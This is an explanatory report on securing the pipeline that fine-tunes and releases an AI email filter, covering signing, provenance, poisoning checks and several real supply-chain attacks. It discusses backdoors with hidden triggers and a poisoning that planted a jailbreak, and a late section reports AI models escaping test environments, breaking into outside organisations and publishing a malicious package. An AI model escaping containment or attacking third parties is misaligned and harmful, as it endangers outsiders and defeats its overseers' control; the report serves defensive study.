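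The frameworks help small teams least. CSET lists 19 functional teams, each with its own chief officer, although it says it doesn't want to prescribe a structure. It advises less experienced organisations to start with simple machine learning and buy from others before building anything advanced. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a small company whose product is the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that eight roles may overwhelm a small team and that merging them weakens the separation of duties, but they don't say which roles to merge first.

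For an email company with two engineers, the most important separation to keep is probably between training a model and approving it. One engineer could do all the work on this week's model while the other reviews the data and test results and signs the release, and they could swap the next week. Neither would be a security specialist, but an intruder who took over one engineer's account could not release a poisoned model without the other's approval.

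## How does a written requirement become a check that the pipeline runs?

A written requirement becomes a check when an engineer writes a pipeline command that fails whenever the requirement isn't met. A CI/CD pipeline runs a list of commands in order. Each command returns a number when it finishes, which is zero if it succeeded, and the pipeline normally stops at the first failure.

Some requirements are simple to turn into checks. For "The model must not have changed since testing", the pipeline compares the model's current hash with the one recorded at testing. "The training data must not be poisoned" is much harder to check because no program can reliably tell whether data is poisoned. The engineer has to choose something measurable instead, such as whether each message came from a known server, and the pipeline checks only that.

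Suppose the email company fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) every week and releases the result to customers, who run it on their own mail servers. Its two engineers take turns as builder, who prepares the model, and reviewer, who approves it. The table shows one way to turn seven requirements into checks:

| Stage | Requirement | Automated check | Who is responsible | Evidence stored | Action on failure |
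|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Train only on unaltered mail from known sources | Compare hashes with those taken at collection, then test the format, labels and mix of sources | Builder, with the reviewer reading a sample | Dataset hash, source counts, reviewer's notes | The pipeline quarantines the batch |
| Base model | Use only an approved, unaltered model | Verify the signature, reject unsafe file formats and scan the files | Reviewer | Signature, list of hashes, scan report | The pipeline deletes the download and keeps the current base model |
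| Dependencies | Install only approved packages | Compare each package with a fixed list of versions and hashes, then scan for known vulnerabilities | Builder, with the reviewer approving changes to the list | The list and the scan report | The pipeline stops before installing anything |
| Training | Record how each model was made | Compare the signed training record with the approved code, data and base model | Builder | The signed record | The pipeline discards the weights |
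| Evaluation | Pass tests set in advance | Compare the scores with written limits | Reviewer | Scores, test emails, hash of the tested model | Last week's model stays in use |
| Release | Ship only the model that passed | Compare hashes again and require a complete AI bill of materials | Reviewer | Signed package and bill of materials | The pipeline publishes nothing |
| Deployment | Run only released models | Verify the signature before loading the model | Builder, on call | A log of every verification | The mail server keeps the old model and alerts the builder |

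Two rules apply to every row. The files that define the checks are in a store where only the reviewer can approve changes, so neither the builder nor a coding agent can loosen a check so that a model passes. Both engineers must approve any override of a failed check, and each override needs a written reason and an expiry date.

### Data

The pipeline calculates a hash of each batch of mail when it is collected and again just before training. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

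Other commands reject messages with missing dates or impossible labels, and stop the run if any source's share of the data differs from the plan by more than two percentage points. That last check would catch an insider who changed the mix. None of these checks would catch forged mail that arrived through a normal source, so the reviewer also reads a random sample.

How well a random sample detects poisoning depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned and someone reads 1,000 at random. The chance that all 1,000 are clean is about (1 − 250/10,000,000)^1,000, or 97.5%, so the sample has a 2.5% chance of containing at least one poisoned document. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading about 119,000 documents, which would take roughly 500 hours at 15 seconds each.

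The email company's own dataset is much smaller. If 250 of its 40,000 messages are forged, a sample of 1,000 is almost certain to include some. A sample of about 480, which takes two hours to read, has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore quick and worthwhile for fine-tuning data, although it is nearly useless for a large web dataset.

All these figures assume the reviewer recognises every forgery they see. If the reviewer spots only one forgery in ten, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 1,000 falls to just under half. The email company also can't sample its base model's training data, because it never receives that data.

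Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents holds for the gibberish attack they tested. But they didn't test whether the hidden behaviour would survive the safety training that usually follows, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. More complicated behaviour might also need more documents.

The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the email company's situation. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference there, so the company can't count on diluting an attack with more clean mail. It also shouldn't treat 250 as a safe limit, since a different attack on a different model might need fewer.

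### Base model

The reviewer approves a base model once, after reading its licence and documentation, but the documentation may not help much. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the standard summary of what a model is and how it was made. Fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations.

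After approval, the pipeline checks every download automatically, starting with the signature. OpenSSF Model Signing, an open format for these signatures, dates from June 2025. A model is usually a folder of files, so the signing program first makes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash. The program then signs the manifest.

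*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature kept in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. The signature can cover the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as well as the weights. This is useful because an attacker can change how a model behaves by editing only its settings.

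The pipeline runs one command to verify a model signed with Sigstore, OpenSSF's free signing service. The command takes the model's folder, the signature file, the identity of the expected signer and the service that confirms that identity. If any file has changed, or someone else signed the model, the command fails and the pipeline stops. Google (2025), which helped build the signing software, says this lets users verify that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers".

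The check is possible only if the publisher signs its models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. If a model is unsigned, the company using it can store the model's hashes when the reviewer approves it and compare later downloads with them. This is weaker, because the first download might already have been tampered with.

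An encrypted connection to the download site cannot replace either method. It protects a model only while the company downloads it, as Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

The next command checks the file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Those instructions can start other programs, so loading the file may run an attacker's code. Safetensors, a widely used alternative, stores only the model's weights and a short description of their names and shapes. The pipeline accepts weights only in this format. It also turns off the setting that lets a model's folder supply its own Python code, because an attacker could put malicious code there instead.

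A scanner then checks the remaining files. ModelScan, one of the tools OpenSSF suggests, reads a model file's instructions without running them and looks for suspicious ones, such as a command to open a network connection. Such scanners look for instructions already known to be dangerous, so a new trick may get past them. Banning the unsafe format is a stronger defence, with the scan as a backup.

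A valid signature proves that the files are unchanged since signing, but the model may still have been trained on tampered data. A safe file format doesn't keep out a backdoor in the weights either, because the backdoor consists of numbers, like the rest of the weights. For ordinary software, NIST's *Introduction* to its DevSecOps demonstration likewise lists signed malicious code among the challenges of code signing.

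### Dependencies

The company keeps a lock file, a list of every outside package it uses with the exact version and hash. The installer refuses any package that doesn't match. If an attacker publishes a malicious package under a familiar name, or replaces an existing version, the pipeline stops before running any of the malicious code. A scanner then checks the listed packages for known vulnerabilities.

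A lock file keeps bad packages as well as good ones, so the risk comes when someone changes the list of packages. The builder or a coding agent may propose a new package, but the pipeline waits until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer checks that there is a good reason to add the package, that its name is right and that it comes from the expected project. This takes a few minutes and would stop most packages that a coding assistant had invented.

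Neither check reveals a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

### Training

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is the main specification for build provenance, the record of how a piece of software was made. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, appears to be the latest approved version (SLSA, 2025). It is backwards compatible with version 1.1 and adds a set of levels for protecting source code. Two further sets, on build environments and dependencies, were still in development.

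SLSA is meant for software packages, but the email company can treat a training run as a build. The inputs are the training code, the dataset and the base model, and the output is a new set of weights. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | What it would mean for the email filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | Nothing | Nothing | An engineer trains on a laptop and keeps no record |
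| Build 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes | A script notes the code version and inputs, but anyone could forge the note |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | A rented training service signs the record itself |
| Build 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | Training runs can't affect one another or reach the signing key |

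The last requirement of level 3 is especially relevant to training because a training script may load dozens of outside packages. A malicious package would run with the script's permissions, and if it could access the signing key, it could produce a valid record for any model.

According to SLSA, level 3 usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms. Two engineers can't make those changes, but they may be able to rent a platform that already has them. Otherwise, level 2 is a realistic goal.

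When training ends, the pipeline reads the signed record and compares the hashes of the code, dataset and base model with the approved ones. If any differ, it discards the weights. The company has to make sure the record includes the dataset and base model, because level 1 requires only the "top-level input" to a build, which for a training run might be just the script.

The training job also signs the new weights. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the job first obtains a certificate tied to its own identity or a developer's. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no permanent key for an intruder to steal. Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a record of every signing. An insider could still sign an unauthorised model in the company's name but couldn't easily hide the signature from anyone who checks the log.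 A simple job could compare the log with the list of approved training runs every hour and alert both engineers to any extra entry.

None of this shows whether the inputs were any good. SLSA doesn't cover code quality or producers who deliberately make malicious software. A package's level is also independent of its dependencies' levels, so the email company could train its model at level 3 from a base model with no provenance.

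SLSA allows someone to create the level 2 record after the fact by rebuilding the software and getting the same result. The email company usually can't do this for a model, because two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights, so its trust in the record depends on the platform.

### Evaluation

The pipeline tests each new model on ordinary mail, on known scams and on scams that the reviewer has disguised. The reviewer writes the limits before seeing any scores. The reviewer should take ideas for the disguises from a published catalogue of attacks, not from memory. Appel cites interviews in which 24% of the machine-learning practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers named, including evasion and poisoning.

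Suppose the filter catches all 300 disguised scams in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of 300 catches in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. A filter that missed more than 1% of such emails would pass this test less than one time in 20. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of emails gives approximately the same bound, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 emails without a miss.

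The calculation assumes that the test emails are independent random draws from the attacks the filter will face in use, and that the reviewer notices every failure. Three hundred small variations on one scam are closer to a single test than to 300. The bound also becomes meaningless if the builder keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same 300 emails, so the reviewer writes new emails each week and doesn't show them to the builder beforehand.

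An adaptive attacker changes tactics after seeing how the filter responds, so the assumption of random draws no longer holds. Scammers send variations until one gets through, then send that one to everybody. Even if the filter misses only 1% of disguised scams in testing, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The filter will then miss every copy of the successful email.

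A hidden trigger is an even bigger problem, because testing 300 emails without it provides no evidence about the scams that contain it. Souly and colleagues also used 300 test prompts to measure their main attack, but they knew the trigger and added it to each prompt.

In the same paper, the poisoned models behaved normally even when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a reviewer who guessed a nearly correct trigger would still see the model pass. They also did about as well on standard tests of ability as models fine-tuned on clean data. The evaluation gate is still worth having because it catches ordinary failures and crude attacks, but the reviewer shouldn't describe a pass as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

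### Release

Once a model has passed, the release job runs through five steps:

1. It calculates the hashes of the files in the release package and compares them with those of the tested model.
2. It writes the AI bill of materials from the files and logs, so that nobody has to fill it in from memory.
3. It stops if any entry lacks a source, a version or a hash.
4. It waits for the reviewer to read the test report and approve the release.
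5. It signs the package, including the bill of materials, and publishes it.

For the email filter, the bill of materials lists the base model, each dataset, the software packages and the training run. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which added support for machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX, which added support for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). The company should use one of those versions or a later one, and state in the file which one it used. The G7 countries' list from May is a reasonable guide to which fields to fill in.

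If someone later reports that a public scam collection was poisoned in June, the engineers can search their bills of materials for it and find every affected release in minutes. But a bill of materials records only what the company entered. Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's lineage (what it was trained or fine-tuned from) without any cryptographic way to verify it. Signing the file shows that nobody has changed it since release, but not that the original entries were true.

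Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's output, each pointing back to the one before. The email company can build a rough version by putting the hash of the signed training record in its bill of materials. Maruseac and colleagues want to extend their signature format to hold details such as training data sources and the hardware used.

Customers also need something more readable. Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards, since existing standards for documenting models leave security out. The pipeline could block publication of a card with an empty security section. The reviewer still has to read the section, because the pipeline couldn't verify its accuracy and a busy builder might paste in last week's text.

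### Deployment

Maruseac recommends verifying a model's signature on upload to a public site, on deployment in an application, and before using the model as an input to another model. The email company does the input check when it downloads the base model, and its customers' mail servers do the deployment check whenever a weekly update arrives.

Before loading an update, the server runs the same verification command, with the company's release job as the expected signer. It also refuses any version on the company's list of withdrawn models. If either check fails, the server alerts the builder and keeps the old model, so the customer still has a working filter. The builder then has to find out whether the cause was a damaged download, an expired setting or an attack. Several failures at once probably mean the problem is on the company's side, and the company should pause the update for everyone.

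The check runs only when the model is loaded. An intruder who already controls the mail server could switch off the check or change the model in memory afterwards. The check also doesn't show that the new model works well on this customer's mail, which requires monitoring. Sharif says that no production system yet signs a model's individual outputs to tie them to a particular version. The server should therefore log the model's version with each verdict, so that when a customer complains about a missed scam, the engineers know which model to examine.

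### NIST's working examples

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has built DevSecOps pipelines for ordinary software that put the SSDF into practice with commercial products. *New Live Guidelines for Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations Practices* (2026) announced the first parts of a live document on 24 March, which NIST updates with new examples and findings as the laboratory work continues. Fourteen technology companies are taking part.

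By the comment round that opened on 24 September, the document had two working examples. NIST's *Example Implementations* describes the products in each:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main platform | Microsoft Azure DevOps | GitLab, on Microsoft Azure |
| Companies supplying products | 6 | 7 |
| Bills of materials for software | Yes | Yes, in a central store |
| Tool for signing and checking SLSA records | None | Yes, with automatic enforcement of policies |
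| Signature checks on running software | None | Yes |
| Tool for fuzz testing | None | None |

NIST says some tools are missing because the supplier couldn't provide the product or the laboratory ran out of time, so the gaps aren't advice to leave those checks out. Both examples use separate environments for building and testing, releasing, and operating the software.

For the email company, the second is the better model. Its pipeline automatically creates bills of materials and SLSA records, puts them in the store and checks them against written policies. The email company's training check would work much the same way, with datasets and weights added to the record.

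The document also comes closer to process-level guidance than most of what NIST has published on secure development. Each demonstration lists the steps, the components, the expected outcome and the SSDF tasks it covers, so an engineer can start from an SSDF task and see what a pipeline does to meet it.

None of the examples covers machine learning, which is outside the project's scope, although NIST names its own AI profile as one of the two guidelines it draws on. As a result, the SSDF analysis listed in the contents of NIST's *Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations (DevSecOps) Practices* goes from practice PW.2 to PW.4, omitting PW.3, the AI profile's practice on checking training data. AI appears in the demonstration mainly as a tool for planning, writing and reviewing ordinary code.

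NIST has listed a third example, "Using Agentic SI", but says more documentation will follow. SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now writes instead of AI because of a September executive order, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Judging by the title, the example will show agents doing development work, not a pipeline that trains a model.

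The email company may still benefit from controlling its coding agent. In October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update reports that, under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. The agent should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. In the email company's pipeline, the agent would have an account that can propose code but can't edit the checks, approve a package or sign a model.

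NIST intends the demonstration for medium-sized and large enterprises and has started with closed-source software in the cloud. A company with two engineers is unlikely to buy products from seven suppliers, but it can copy the design with free tools such as Sigstore.

NIST's *SSDF Analysis* breaks the framework's tasks into smaller objectives, one of which is to tell the right people when security requirements change. NIST also leaves the method for doing this out of the demonstration because organisations differ so much. The email company would have to choose its own method, as well as write every check on its data and weights.

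## Is there evidence that following the guidance prevents attacks?

There is good evidence that particular safeguards would have stopped particular attacks on AI software, but much less evidence that a company becomes safer by following a whole code or framework. In three of the four attacks below, the compromised project already used a safeguard that the guidance recommends. The guidance helps least with a problem that became known in 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

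### Four attacks on AI software

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses the NullBulge attacks of 2024 to explain why AI supply chains need protection. It says a group put malicious code into widely used AI tools, stole data and spread ransomware. By contrast, *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes one Californian who pretended to belong to a Russian group. He posted a program on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, that was supposed to make AI art but gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. He admitted that at least three people did. One was a Disney employee, and the man used work passwords he reached through that person's personal computer to download 1.1 terabytes of data from Disney's internal chat channels.

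In *NullBulge*, SentinelOne found a wider campaign. One add-on for an AI art tool installed fake OpenAI and Anthropic software libraries that collected passwords saved in web browsers. Similar tools appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. SentinelOne connects the ransomware to add-ons for a driving game, not to the AI tools.

Canada's suggested remedies include signed artefacts and bills of materials. Signing would have helped little here, because the add-on's GitHub page never held clean code and the attacker could have signed the malicious version himself. A bill of materials would have listed the fake libraries under familiar names. The most useful safeguard would have been a person checking where each package came from, since the add-on's list of required packages pointed to custom files instead of the official ones. Even if Disney had required this check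 throughout its own pipelines, it could still have lost the data, because the attack began on an employee's personal computer.

In December 2024, an attacker compromised the build pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition. The project had adopted Trusted Publishing, a feature of the Python download site PyPI that replaces permanent upload passwords with short-lived ones tied to a project's pipeline. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the pipeline reuses to save time. The pipeline itself then built and published malicious releases, with genuine records of where they came from.

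The attacker then published a second round of malicious releases using an old, permanent upload token, perhaps left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. Ultralytics could truthfully have ticked a checklist item for using short-lived credentials while the old token still worked.

Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, count four malicious releases of the Ultralytics package, which were available for more than 12 hours and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the four was meant to fix the problem, according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*. Wiz also notes that the flaw resembled one already reported elsewhere in the same organisation's code.

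In March 2026, attackers got into LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models from many companies, through Trivy, a compromised vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline ran. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three causes: the pipeline didn't require a specific version of the scanner, so it could pick up a compromised one; every step shared one environment; and that environment held the permanent passwords for publishing releases. They believe that the altered scanner read those passwords and that the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

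The two malicious LiteLLM versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them, and were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that customers who ran its official packaged version were safe, because that version uses a fixed list of dependencies. Reviewing LiteLLM's source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers never changed the main copy. A team that had ticked "scan dependencies" was attacked because of how it ran the scan.

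The fourth attack, in May 2026, was a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and reached more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to a developer's device and found no effect on its main infrastructure. Mistral's compromised JavaScript packages didn't work, but its compromised Python package collected credentials from Linux machines. Each of these packages was available for about three hours.

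The 84 malicious TanStack package files came with valid signed build records. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers put their code into a shared cache, as in the Ultralytics attack, and then took a short-lived signing credential from the build machine's memory. The records correctly named the project and its pipeline, so a user who checked for the expected builder would still have accepted the packages.

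The build service met SLSA's level 2, which would be a realistic goal for the email company. SLSA says a level 3 service would have blocked this route. It has an interest in defending its scheme, but the claim is convincing because level 3 requires that no build can tamper with a cache another build uses. SLSA also accepts that its levels don't cover the mistake that let the attackers in, which was a setting that ran strangers' proposed code with the project's permissions.

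### Which safeguards would have helped?

The table shows which of five safeguards would probably have protected users from each attack. The first three are for people who install packages, and the last two are for the projects that publish them.

| Safeguard | NullBulge | Ultralytics | LiteLLM | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan packages for known vulnerabilities | No | No | No | No |
| Install only packages with a valid build record | No | Second round only | Only if LiteLLM normally published such records | No |
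| Wait a week before installing a new release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolate the steps of the pipeline from one another | Not relevant | First round only | Yes | Yes |
| Use only short-lived credentials | Not relevant | Second round only | Yes | No |

Scanning for known vulnerabilities fails in every column because nobody had yet reported the malicious releases. A company could still find out afterwards that it had installed one by scanning again.

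The waiting period does best, although it is one of the simplest measures. The malicious releases in three of the attacks were gone within hours or a day, so a company that waited a week would never have installed them. LiteLLM now plans a waiting period for its own dependencies. The rule needs an exception for urgent fixes, because ETSI's guide suggests patching critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours. It also depends on somebody else checking new releases promptly, because if everyone only waited, the malicious versions would still be there a week later.

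Monitoring could have shortened the TanStack attack. Both pipeline runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA says an alert for packages published by a failed run would have revealed the problem within minutes. For the email company, such an alert would be a small addition to the job that compares its signing log with its approved training runs.

In its 2024 report on Ultralytics, PyPI warned projects about shared caches and the risky setting, and recommended a free tool that finds such mistakes. Attackers exploited the same two weaknesses in TanStack's pipeline 17 months later. TanStack publishes its packages on a different site, so its developers may never have read PyPI's warning. PyPI also wrote that a handful of good practices is "enough to avoid becoming a target", but gave no supporting figures.

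None of the four attacks involved training data or model weights, so they provide little evidence about whether the AI-specific parts of the guidance work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a more relevant case. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text planted a weakness that let users get around the model's safety rules. A record of data sources would only have helped DeepSeek trace the text afterwards. Poisoning may be more common than the known cases suggest, because a poisoned model can behave normally for years, while a stolen password or a cryptocurrency miner tends to get noticed.

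Case studies like these are more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring success. An attack that a signature check stops rarely leads to a public report, so nobody can tell from the known cases how often the guidance works.

### When the model is the intruder

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety restrictions because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the test environment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI took responsibility, it described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

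Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models attacked real organisations during security tests. The tests were meant to run offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In one case the model carried out a supply-chain attack by publishing a malicious package on PyPI.

The models don't seem to have set out to harm outsiders. In the earliest case, from January 2026, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit. It then attacked an outside machine that it mistook for part of the exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

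Most of these details come from the companies themselves, though both have brought in outsiders, which should make the accounts more reliable. OpenAI (2026) asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the July breach, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models behaved. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four cases.

Some of the existing guidance applies to a model that causes a breach. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's list recommends sandboxes (isolated environments) for training, limits on AI systems' ability to communicate externally, and emergency shutdown procedures. But it puts the sandboxes under data poisoning and the communication limits under prompt injection, where the purpose is to protect the AI system from outsiders. An engineer who read the list that way could build a sandbox that keeps attackers out but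 that a model could escape fairly easily.

OpenAI could have ticked the checklist item on sandboxes in July, and Anthropic could have ticked one on offline testing. A simple automated check would probably have been enough for Anthropic. Before each test, the pipeline would try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and the test wouldn't start if the connection succeeded. The same check wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because its models used a software vulnerability to create a way out after the test had started.

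Most guidance is written for attackers unlike a model under test, which starts inside the network, often with permission to run code, and can try many routes in a single night. Staff screening and contracts, two common protections against malicious insiders, have no effect on it. The most relevant advice may be the 2023 Guidelines' rule on untrusted models, which developers could apply to the models they train as well as those they download.

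Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as a threat, alongside states, insiders and terrorist groups. They also argue that no framework gives concrete guidance on protecting AI systems from tampering. Their main concern is attackers who secretly alter a model, which is a different problem from a model that attacks others. But AI control, one of the four approaches they recommend, suits both problems. Developers using it assume they can never be certain a model is sound, so they monitor what it does and block harmful actions.

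OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face breach wasn't enough. The company reduced the connections between its test environments and the internet but kept some for tasks such as logging and authentication. In September, an agent in training got online anyway and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and used other AI agents to look for weaknesses. They found some in almost every remaining connection.

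OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that lets agents practise browsing without touching real sites. The company's test agents still found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws.

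OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI says the higher security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

Anthropic made a similar change in October after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company extended an earlier restriction and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

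Removing the connection is a stronger measure than anything the checklists say about test environments, and it directly addresses what went wrong. It has been in place for only about two months, which is too short a time to tell how well it works. A small company could copy part of it. The email filter can only sort messages, but the company's coding agent can run commands, so the two engineers could restrict the agent to downloading approved packages from an internal store, with no other internet access.

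### Evidence on security checklists in general

Ordinary cybersecurity has had checklists for much longer, and there is some evidence on their effects. Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the UK government, covers five basic controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government has reported that organisations with these controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance, which is encouraging evidence for short checklists.

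Organisations that apply for the certificate may already be more careful than others, so the insurance figure doesn't prove that certification reduces claims. Suppose careful organisations make eight claims a year for every 10,000 policies and careless ones make 100. If only careful organisations apply, those with certificates will make 92% fewer claims even if the scheme changes nothing. This difference in care probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since firewalls and updates do stop common attacks, but the figure can't show how much of the gap is due to the controls.

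The result also may not apply to AI pipelines. Cyber Essentials mainly defends against common internet attacks, and its controls don't cover training data or build records. A certified company could still have installed the malicious version of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM itself had more demanding credentials. TechInformed reports that the company advertised certification to SOC 2 Type 2, an audit of how a company's controls worked over a period of time, and to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. But its pipeline kept permanent publishing passwords where every step could read them.

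This could mean that the standards are too general to catch such a weakness, or that the assessment was poor. The compliance start-up Delve reportedly handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Delve, which was already facing an anonymous accusation about its work, denies issuing fake reports and says independent auditors write the final ones. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek both certificates again with a different firm and was looking for independent auditors. Either way, customers who relied on the certificates had no easy way to discover the problem.

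Governments also disagree about what belongs on a list. For *A First Look at Governments' Enterprise Security Guidance*, Ruth, Obu and colleagues searched for the security advice that 41 countries give to organisations. They found some from every country except Russia, whose sites they may have been unable to reach. Seventeen countries had guidance on AI. The United States had 18 general-purpose documents.

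The team then compared documents from ten countries that set out the most essential controls. Only two of the 166 controls it found appeared in all ten documents. Any two countries' lists differed by about 53% on average, and the lists from the US, the UK and Australia differed nearly as much, although the three countries are close allies. Some countries gave a control one general sentence and others gave it several pages of instructions. In a few places the advice was directly contradictory.

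Ruth and colleagues attribute most of these differences to subjective opinion based on limited evidence. If strong evidence had identified the ten most effective controls, ten governments would probably agree on more than two. Different lists could each reduce attacks, but the team didn't measure whether organisations that followed the advice had fewer breaches. The team also cites earlier research that found gaps and inaccuracies in three industries' compliance standards, so an organisation can comply fully and still be exposed.

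It is harder to test whether AI guidance prevents attacks, because the guidance is newer and voluntary. EN 304 223 has no certificates and US federal suppliers don't have to submit SSDF declarations, so it is hard even to count who follows the guidance. A survey could ask developers whether they follow the NIST profile, but a company that had adopted six of its tasks and one that had adopted 48 would both say yes. It would be more useful to ask whether the last release was signed and who checked the signature.

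### How a trial could work

None of the studies described earlier compared attacks on organisations that followed AI security guidance with attacks on similar organisations that didn't. A controlled trial could make this comparison at a reasonable cost by using staged attacks.

Real attacks are too rare for a study of ordinary size to measure whether following the guidance prevents them. Suppose 2% of companies suffer a successful attack on their pipeline each year, and following good guidance would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to track about 2,300 companies that follow the guidance and 2,300 that don't for a year. They would still miss any attack that the victims never noticed.

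A much smaller trial would be enough if it used staged attacks. Researchers could recruit about 85 small companies that train or fine-tune models and randomly split them into two groups. One group would get a short checklist, and the other would get the same checklist plus a written procedure that answers the five questions for each item. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem in the Cyber Essentials figure, because careful companies would be about equally common in both groups.

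Some months later, testers would stage a harmless attack on each company, such as swapping a model file after it had been tested or adding marked fake examples to a training set. Managers would agree to this beforehand, but the engineers wouldn't know the date. The testers would record whether anyone noticed within a week and whether the pipeline stopped. If 30% of the checklist group and 60% of the procedure group caught the attack, a trial with 42 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The checklist group could receive the procedures a year later, giving those companies a reason to stay in the trial.

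An independent team should choose the staged attacks, because the people who wrote the procedures would probably pick ones that the procedures cover. The team should draw the attacks from real incidents and include at least one that neither document mentions. The trial should also record the hours each company spends, since a procedure that detects twice as many attacks but takes half of an engineer's week would not suit a company with two engineers.

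A cheaper study could start immediately with open-source projects, whose pipeline files and change histories are public. Researchers could count how many AI projects used the risky setting from the TanStack attack in each month since 2024, and see whether the number fell after PyPI's warning in December 2024 or only after the worm in May 2026. This would measure whether developers act on advice, but not whether acting on it reduces attacks.
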